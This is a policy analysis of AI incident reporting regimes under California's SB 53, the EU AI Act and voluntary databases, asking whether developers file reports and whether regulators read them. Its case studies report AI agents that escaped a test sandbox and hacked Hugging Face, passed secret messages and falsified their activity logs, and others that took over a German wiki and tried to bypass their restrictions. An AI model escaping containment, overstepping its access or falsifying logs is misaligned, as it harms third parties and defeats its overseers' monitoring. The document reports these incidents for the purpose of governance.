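# Mandatory registries of AI incidents and evaluations: whether developers file and whether regulators look

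## What an AI incident or evaluation registry is, and what counts as using it

An AI incident registry is a shared collection of records of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. An evaluation registry holds the results of structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. One body keeps the records in a set format, and others file or read them. Medicine, aviation and banking have had registries for decades, but they are new for AI. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU AI Act requires providers of some AI systems to report serious incidents to public authorities.

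Few other governments require anything similar. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts four jurisdictions with such mandates for general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists only the EU, California and, from 2027, New York. The two counts probably differ over what an incident is, since China's rule has companies report "illegal content". Of the 105 entries on serious incident reporting in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 78 record the absence of any rule. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting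 incidents and sharing near misses, which are events that could have caused reportable harm but did not.

### What the records hold

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own through software tools, sends a customer's bank details to a stranger. A useful incident record would give the date, the system and its version, who was harmed and how badly, the likely cause, and what the company did next. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three reporting forms that weight these items differently. The European Commission's draft template identifies the product by serial number and software version, includes a few open questions about cause, and leaves firm conclusions to a later report. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, gives more space to how people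 were using the system and sorts causes from the outset into categories such as overreliance and intentional misuse. The OECD started from 88 criteria and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. The third form, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, calls for more technical documentation. The forms differ because their purpose is unsettled, and a form that supports causal analysis has to be longer than one that only alerts an official.

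Every registry also needs a reporting threshold, the level of harm or risk at which an event becomes reportable. Sidhu and colleagues found that most policy definitions cover only harm that has already happened, while some public databases also include near misses.

An evaluation record describes a test. The World Internet Conference defines safety evaluation as an assessment of a system's "capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential impacts". An outsider can use the record only if it names the model version, the test, the conditions (which safeguards were on, which tools the model could use), the result, and the developer's conclusion. A score alone means little, because the same model can look harmless with its safeguards on and dangerous with them off.

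An evaluation can be due at a known time, such as a model's release, so an official can notice when one is missing. An incident report is due only after something has gone wrong. An empty incident registry may therefore mean that products are safe or that companies aren't reporting incidents, and the registry alone doesn't show which.

CSET distinguishes three kinds of reporting: mandatory reporting by organisations that regulations oblige to file, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. It argues for running all three together because each has gaps on its own. In US healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. The intended user, the person or body the registry exists to inform, may be a regulator deciding whether to investigate, a doctor choosing a treatment,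 an investor, or another developer with a similar product.

### Four steps from an event to a decision

A registry works only if someone files the record, the record is complete, the intended user opens it, and a decision changes as a result. The nine cases that follow are assessed on all four conditions, and a count of filed records shows only whether the first is met.

Before an incident reaches a registry, somebody must detect the harm, recognise that an AI system had a part in it, write it down, and pass the account to someone who reports it. The event must also fit the registry's definition. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps for the public databases, and most of them apply to official registries as well. Companies can miss events at the first step, detection. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors,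 reported 38.3% of incidents. Under-reporting is the gap between the events that companies should have filed and those they did file. It is hard to measure because it requires an independent estimate of how many events there were.

A record filed on time can still be useless if it lacks the details needed to explain the incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator needs to find the cause of an agent's failure: logs of its activity, documentation of and access to the system, and details of the tools it used. In the bank-details example, the agent may have followed a malicious instruction hidden in an email, or it may have misread an honest request. These failures need different remedies, and only the logs would show which one occurred. Public databases usually lack such material because it is sensitive and nobody has to disclose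 it. A loose reporting threshold can also keep important information out of a registry. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on US data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Under these laws, companies did not disclose breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches.

Consulting a registry means opening its records in order to make a decision. Lawmakers far more readily impose a duty to file, which binds the company that holds the information, than a duty to consult, which requires someone to check the registry before acting. Many US states impose a duty to consult on doctors before they prescribe certain drugs. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* treats as a mature model, combines a 72-hour deadline with a named supervisory authority and fines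 for failing to notify. All three serve to get notices filed, but none obliges an official to search old notices before deciding a new case.

The last step is the hardest to observe. An official may open an investigation, order a recall, issue a warning, or drop a suspicion that the records do not support, and each of these counts as use. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expected reports of adverse events to work largely through regulators' existing powers and to expose gaps in those powers. For that to happen, regulators must be able to interpret the reports. A rising number of reports can reflect more harm per use, more use, or more willingness to report. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025.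 Conversations in which users sought support on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million over the same period, so the rate of harm fell even though the total rose. The figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's published percentages to every chatbot on the market, but an official who saw only the first pair would wrongly conclude that the products were becoming less safe.

A registry might improve behaviour even if nobody reads it, because companies that must report their failures will try to have fewer. This effect would probably fade, though, once companies learned that their reports went unread. The same research by Kesari found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average, and Wei and Heim suggest deterrence as a possible reason. But attorneys general can sue, so companies that file to them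 have reason to expect their reports to be read.

### Seven choices in the design of a reporting system

Wei and Heim, two researchers at the think tank RAND, give the most systematic account of how such systems differ. They drew on the literature and on reporting systems in nine US industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) to derive seven dimensions, each a choice that a designer has to make.

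| Dimension | The choice | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | What the system is for | Learning from failures, or holding those responsible to account |
| Actors | Who files and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Which sort of event belongs | Safety, rights, security |
| Level of risk materialization | How far towards harm an event must go | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event |
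| Enforcement | What makes people file | Legal mandate, or voluntary choice |
| Anonymity | Who learns the reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous |
| Post-reporting actions | What the receiver does next | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

A registry's goal constrains most other choices about its design. Learning from incidents requires candour, and people are less candid with a body that can fine them, so few systems pursue both learning and accountability. Since 1975, airline staff have sent over two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. The system encourages candour because NASA does not regulate airlines and removes names from the reports, and the regulator cannot use them for enforcement, with some exceptions. Much of the reports' value lies in near misses. In one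 hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a registry restricted to serious harm would have missed nearly all of them.

The aviation design has worked less well elsewhere, however. When the US railroad regulator copied it, again with NASA as the administrator, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

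Six of the seven dimensions concern how reports are submitted and what they cover. The seventh lists what the receiver might do with them, but does not measure how often it does so. The framework is therefore a good guide to filing and completeness, but a limited guide to whether receivers consult the reports. All its cases are American, and Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits.

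### The voluntary collections and their readers

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) observes that voluntary initiatives still do most of the reporting of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor started with support from the non-profit Partnership on AI, takes submissions from anyone, mostly news articles, and human editors review them. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor scans 150,000 news sources and sorts the stories with language models. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database and 9,218 in the monitor, plus 5,312 hazards, though the monitor often splits one event into several entries. Both tend to miss incidents that the press misses. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had supplied half of the database's incidents as of May 2024.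 The database aims to teach product managers, risk officers and engineers to avoid technical failures, but Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, concluded that it falls short of this aim because news reports carry too little detail. There is little evidence about who uses either collection. The AI Incident Database lists public policy researchers among its current users but not regulators. The OECD says that it intends its monitor to support "policy and regulatory decisions". Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago (2023), in *When Artificial Intelligence Fails*, interviewed people behind four databases and described regulators as people who could benefit. Nobody appears to have measured how often regulators consult either collection before making decisions.

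The nearest evidence comes from the 42 AI risk and safety professionals whom Mengesha and colleagues consulted between January and April 2026. Across sectors, they kept up with incidents through news alerts, personal networks and ad hoc searches. In financial firms, compliance teams relied on news links that colleagues passed around. Only five of the 42 worked in government policy, research or regulation. The consultation tested demand for a new method, so it may also have attracted people who were already dissatisfied. Still, it suggests that professionals can get most of their information elsewhere even when a well-stocked public database exists.

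### Three explanations for use and neglect

People with access to a registry may ask a colleague instead, possibly because the registry's forms and search functions are hard to use or because it is poorly linked to the tools they already work in. Complaints of this kind are easy to find. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another, and that makes the data hard to combine. The OECD monitor does not allow bulk downloads and exports at most 100 results at a time.

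Legacy habit is the tendency to keep asking colleagues, phoning the company or reading the news because the job has always been done that way. The habit can continue after the reasons for it are gone, but it can also be sensible if the person on the phone knows more than the record contains.

Institutional incentives, which include penalties, liability, staffing, and who benefits from the record, affect both companies and regulators. Companies that fear lawsuits may file less or keep thinner documentation. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from discovery in court. Some agencies may avoid soliciting reports because many reports about an industry can reflect badly on its regulator. An office without staff to read reports also gains little by collecting more.

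These explanations lead to different predictions. If infrastructure is the obstacle, a better form or search tool should raise use without any change in the law. If habit is the obstacle, use should stay low after the tool improves and rise slowly as new staff arrive or the old channel closes. If incentives are the obstacle, use should follow mandates, penalties and budgets, even where the software is poor. The explanations overlap, and an official who phones the company instead of using the registry may do so for all three reasons. The most informative cases are those where only one condition changed, such as when doctors became legally required to check a database they already had.

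## California's reports to its Office of Emergency Services

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first law of its kind in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Reports under the law go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also prepares the state for wildfires and earthquakes. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES, runs the reporting portal.

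SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, another bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut down a dangerous model, and give the state's Attorney General unredacted safety records on request. After the veto, Newsom commissioned the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The group recommended mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. SB 53 adopted that advice, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators shortly before the bill passed.

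### What a developer must file

The Act's definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, describe a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only the large ones must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state.

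There are four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require harm to have occurred.

| What happens | What makes it reportable |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs), alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results |
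| The developer or user loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour | The behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The second and fourth rows both depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

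A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly committee's staff expected developers who had done this to still file with Cal OES within the 15 days. The Act encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

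The report can be brief. The Act's reporting section, also on Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not require the activity logs or tool records that Ezell and colleagues consider necessary to explain an agent's failure. A company may, but need not, amend its report when it learns more.

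Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, perhaps before any release. They must do this every three months unless they inform the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule." Cal OES invites both incident reports and summaries on its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to the portal. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents.

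Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send and may review those from the public. This duty to read the reports is unusually explicit but narrow. The office does not have to investigate, reply or make any decision, and the duty does not extend to the risk summaries, which the same section requires only to be handled securely. The office or the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

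Outsiders will see very little of this information, because incident reports, risk summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law under which people request state documents. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report can leave out incidents reported by the public that the office chooses not to review.

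The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. The state also has to learn that a company withheld a report before it can penalise it. The Act helps with this mainly by protecting whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can tell the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the disclosure rules.

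### How late amendments narrowed the definition

The committee's analysis lists the changes made to the bill after it first passed that committee, 10 votes to none. To answer opponents' concerns, the bill's negotiators narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". They also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. The Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and the California Department of Technology will instead recommend changes to the Legislature each year from 2027.

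The Act's whistleblower chapter still defines critical safety incidents more broadly. Under *Labor Code section 1107*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the theft of a model's weights counts if it leads to property damage or loss, even if the model is not a frontier model. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects but does not require companies to file reports, so an engineer could be responsible for managing a kind of incident that the employer never has to report.

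*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The positions on record fit that account. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the Legislature amended it. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it. Some of the other changes had a different rationale. The higher revenue threshold, for example, spares smaller companies. Limiting incidents to those with actual harm, however, mainly reduced what the largest developers would have to report to the state.

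### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking abilities when AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No person directed the intrusion. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

The event is closer to what the Act was meant to cover than the official verdict suggests. OpenAI lost control of its models, but there were no reports of death or injury, so the loss-of-control category does not apply. The agents' conduct matched two items on the catastrophic-risk list, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, but that category also appears to require mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. OpenAI found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data, and damage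 on that scale looks very unlikely.

Deception is the harder case, because it is the only category that requires no injury or damage. The law excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published that month, overstated the exclusion by reporting that it expressly covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups to which OpenAI had given limited access, published a report on the incident. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying logs is at least arguably a deceptive way of subverting a developer's monitoring.

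The remaining question would be whether this behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the Act does not define further. The developer decides this first, with little outside scrutiny, and has no reason to file if it reads the phrase strictly. Public discussion has largely overlooked this category. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, described reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and did not mention deception.

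### The hearing of 10 August

Legislators questioned the companies and Cal OES at a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Jonathan Snow, head of the office's Homeland Security Division, described recent incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real businesses. He acknowledged that the state had learned of them through "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation".

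Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the portal had received any reports. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not give a number of reports or say which threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan then listed several, covering computing power, company size, injuries or deaths, and a billion dollars in damage. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the falsified logs. The office had not changed its position by September, when a spokesperson defended the reporting rule to Mission Local.

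Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A company can comply without ever filing an incident report if nothing it does crosses the threshold. The risk summaries are a better test of compliance because they are due on a schedule. The law had been in force for seven months, so a large frontier developer that assessed internal risks regularly and kept to the default interval should have sent at least two. Snow told the committee that the office "can receive" these summaries and would use them to look for patterns that attackers might exploit. He did not say whether any had arrived, and nobody asked him specifically about them.

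Snow also said that after the incidents, the cybersecurity center briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations and scheduled further meetings. Although the first reports had already come in, the center was, according to Snow, still writing procedures for deciding how to respond, and which agencies to involve, when a company reports an extreme AI event.

### When the clock starts

SB 53 limits the time between when someone notices an incident and when the government or the public hears about it, but not how long the incident can go unnoticed. For the Hugging Face breach, the time from discovery to disclosure was short. The agents were active on the open internet from 9 to 13 July, according to the Assembly's background paper. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI as the source, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. If the Act had applied, OpenAI's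 report would have been due around the start of August, more than a week after its public announcement.

The first gap was longer and is harder to date. Mission Local reported that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Snow told the hearing that the company had seen similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the breach and had not managed to fix it in time. The Act does not define "discovering", so it is uncertain whether the 15 days would start with warnings of this kind or only once the company understood what it had found.

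Anthropic's case shows how far detection can lag. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, testified that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to review about 141,000 logs from its own tests. The review found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet, so the models had not escaped from a sealed environment, though they had been told they had no access. Anthropic published the findings on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Under a 15-day limit that starts at discovery, a company that acted this quickly would have been on time however old the incidents were, while one that never searched its logs would have had no deadline.

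The usual reason for starting a reporting deadline at discovery is that a government cannot reasonably fine a company for failing to report an incident the company does not know about. But this rule gives developers no reason to look for incidents. Some incidents also become public by other routes long afterwards. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

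### Reports received and the people who read them

Cal OES has published no count of the reports it has received. In August 2026, the office's own list, *Reports to the Legislature*, included nothing on AI incidents. The state's register of compulsory reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed that the first annual report was due on 1 January 2027 and that nothing had been filed yet.

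That report could also come late. Margolis found in *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports* that the same office had for years missed legal deadlines for reviews of fires and other disasters, and that more than 100 reviews were years overdue. The AI report should be much easier to write if there are few incidents to summarise, but the office's record suggests that a legal deadline alone may not be enough to get it written.

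Cal OES also has not published how many people read AI reports or what they cost. The cybersecurity center has many other duties, including helping more than 1,300 water districts, some of them very small, at a time when attackers had recently broken into water systems in several states. One sign that the office has recruited from the field is that Michael Chen, who contributed to a November 2026 study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace while at the University of Oxford, has since moved to Cal OES. The study does not describe his job there.

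The public record cannot show whether the office reads the filings it receives, or whether it has received any. A lack of risk summaries would be much more worrying than a lack of incident reports, which would be unsurprising given the high reporting threshold. But the Act does not provide for the public to be told if no summaries arrive, because the annual report has to cover only incidents.

### The argument over the threshold

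Defending the narrow threshold, the office's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Newsom's office added that the law was designed to be updated as threats change. At the hearing, Snow said the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change. In the meantime, Snow said, it was cooperating directly with the companies.

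Events in July gave this position some support. The companies volunteered more than the four-item form would have required, and OpenAI promised a full post-mortem. Bauer-Kahan said the voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53, "given the limitations of it". An office with few specialists could also be overwhelmed by minor events if the law required developers to report every odd test result. OpenAI's outside investigators had billions of agent actions to go through after a single incident.

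But voluntary disclosure lets the company choose what outsiders see. OpenAI confined METR and Redwood Research to an 18-day window, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, praised their report but said it did not establish what OpenAI knew and when. A voluntary system also does not show what companies that disclose less have found. When KQED reported on the breach in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. Meta did so later, and the German incident became public only through the press.

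*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI research institute GovAI, proposes the most specific changes. It recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Either change could have made the Hugging Face breach reportable. SB 53 already covers internal use in principle, so the important change in California would be to the harm requirement.

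The brief's other recommendations deal with what happens once an event is reportable. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make agents' actions easier to attribute reliably. Serious events would trigger independent investigations. Companies would have to plan repairs, governments would check that they had made them, and the lessons would go to the whole industry. The brief also suggests piloting "safe harbor" protections for companies that report early and candidly. These proposals address whether reports are complete and whether they lead to action, as well as whether companies file. Without them, a wider threshold would mostly give Cal OES more short statements to read. The preservation rule would also help developers detect incidents after the fact, since Anthropic could find its three cases only because it had kept the logs.

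Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for more information on the purpose of SB 53. It describes the law as a way out of a dilemma in which acting early risks bad rules and acting late risks serious harm. The state trusts companies to manage their own risks, collects evidence, and verifies it. The paper argues that California will need to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government, and treats the sorting of incoming reports as one of the choices that will shape the system for years. If the law is meant to provide early evidence, a reporting threshold that usually requires injuries or a billion-dollar loss delivers much of that evidence too late.

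Wiener's view of the law shifted over the summer. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that in February he said it was too soon to judge the law and predicted that audit rules might return under the next governor. In July he still called the law strong but considered the work unfinished. By September he was telling Mission Local that the Hugging Face incident would have fallen under SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Nobody can test that claim, and Wiener was running for Congress when he made it. Calvin claimed less, saying that SB 1047's compulsory audits could have helped prevent such incidents. Neither man was mainly asking for a longer list of reportable events. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that on 4 September, Wiener and two legislators from other states called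 on AI companies to negotiate an independently verified agreement to pace development, which they presented as an addition to government action.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). At the hearing, Guru pointed out that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and she suggested that legislators consider whether the computing threshold is still at the right level. Lowering it would cover more developers and models, but developers would usually still not have to report an intrusion that hurt nobody unless the definition of an incident also changed.

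No amendment appears to have passed. GovAI still cited California's threshold as a gap on 18 September, and Carnegie's study, published on 10 November, treated adequate incident reporting as something the state had not yet secured.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

Two other states have followed California with similar laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Illinois's SB 315 made the state the first to require third-party safety audits, which California dropped while negotiating its own law. An auditor might find an incident that the developer had missed or had decided not to report. New York's deadline is shorter than California's, so officials would learn of incidents sooner, but only once a company has noticed an event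 and accepted that it qualifies.

Congress may replace the California, New York and Illinois reporting systems. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* examines a federal bill that would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. The sponsor's summary names all three states' laws among those the bill would displace. According to the post, nothing in the bill ties this override to the new federal duties, so the ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the federal transparency requirements.

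SB 53 already lets Cal OES designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state's. The federal rule does not have to provide for any report to California, so the state could stop receiving incident reports because of its own law before its registry has published any figures.

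## Incident and model reports to the EU AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, although Cal OES had found that the breach fell below California's threshold. Commission officials have since confirmed receiving some incident reports, said that another never arrived, and explained why they asked the companies follow-up questions. Cal OES has disclosed much less about the filings it receives.

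The Act has two reporting channels. Both apply to providers, the companies that develop a model or system and put it on the market. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for schools, for police forces or for managing workers. These providers report to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, and must also list their systems in an EU database.

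| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 55 | Article 73 for incidents, Articles 49 and 71 for registration |
| Who receives incident reports | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| Time limit in the Act | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 10 after a death, or 2 for the gravest categories |
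| Other records | Model Reports, from companies that signed the Code of Practice | An entry in the EU database |
| Position in December 2026 | Duties apply, and the Commission can impose fines | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

### What counts as serious, and how fast companies must report

Article 3(49), as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper adds that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague.

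The list is wider than California's in some respects. It covers breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and includes injuries regardless of how the system caused them. But it has no category like California's for models that deceive their developers. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* examines how companies could apply the threshold uniformly, since classifying an event as serious starts the procedure.

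The Act sets no deadline in days for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, quotes the Act as requiring providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should ease some companies' fear of liability.

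The compliance guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* summarises the limits for high-risk systems, which are more exact. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for widespread infringements and the most severe categories. The first report can be incomplete. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, explains that the provider must then investigate, assess the risk, take corrective action and file a complete report, which California does not require.

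### The model reports

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how a provider can show that it complies with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

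Signatories with the most advanced models send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. It documents how the company evaluated the model, under what conditions internal or outside testers attacked it, how the company assessed systemic risks, and how it reports incidents. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) expected the first of these reports in spring 2026 and described evaluations, documentation and incident reports as one pipeline, in which evaluations produce claims about risk, documentation lets a regulator check those claims, and incident reports show where they were wrong.

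The Hugging Face breach would be a good occasion for an official to compare the incident report with OpenAI's earlier account of how it tested its models' hacking abilities. No public statement shows that anyone has done this, and the Commission does not appear to have published how many Model Reports it holds.

The reports also depend on what companies say about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Verification needs access to the models, and the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders, according to AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect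 Europeans. Will they?*

### What companies filed in the summer of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic sent the Commission their first notices of their incidents before speaking publicly about them, on 21 July and 30 July respectively. Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that each company had informed them "bilaterally", according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials expected more information and had not decided whether to follow up formally. The reporting duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not demand documents or impose fines until 2 August 2026.

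The Commission found the next case harder to explain. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems took over parts of DseWiki, a collaborative German website for developers. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The agents stored results, shared links and answers with one another, and left hints for later agents. Some also tried to bypass their own restrictions and exploit the site's security flaws.

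Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked about the wiki on 7 September. He said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it, but he would not say when it had arrived, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Eleven days later, the Brussels news outlet Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Either Regnier meant the earlier report on Hugging Face, or OpenAI reported the wiki incident only after the researchers had exposed the agents, and Euractiv did not count that as reporting. Neither account shows that the Office knew about the wiki before the press did.

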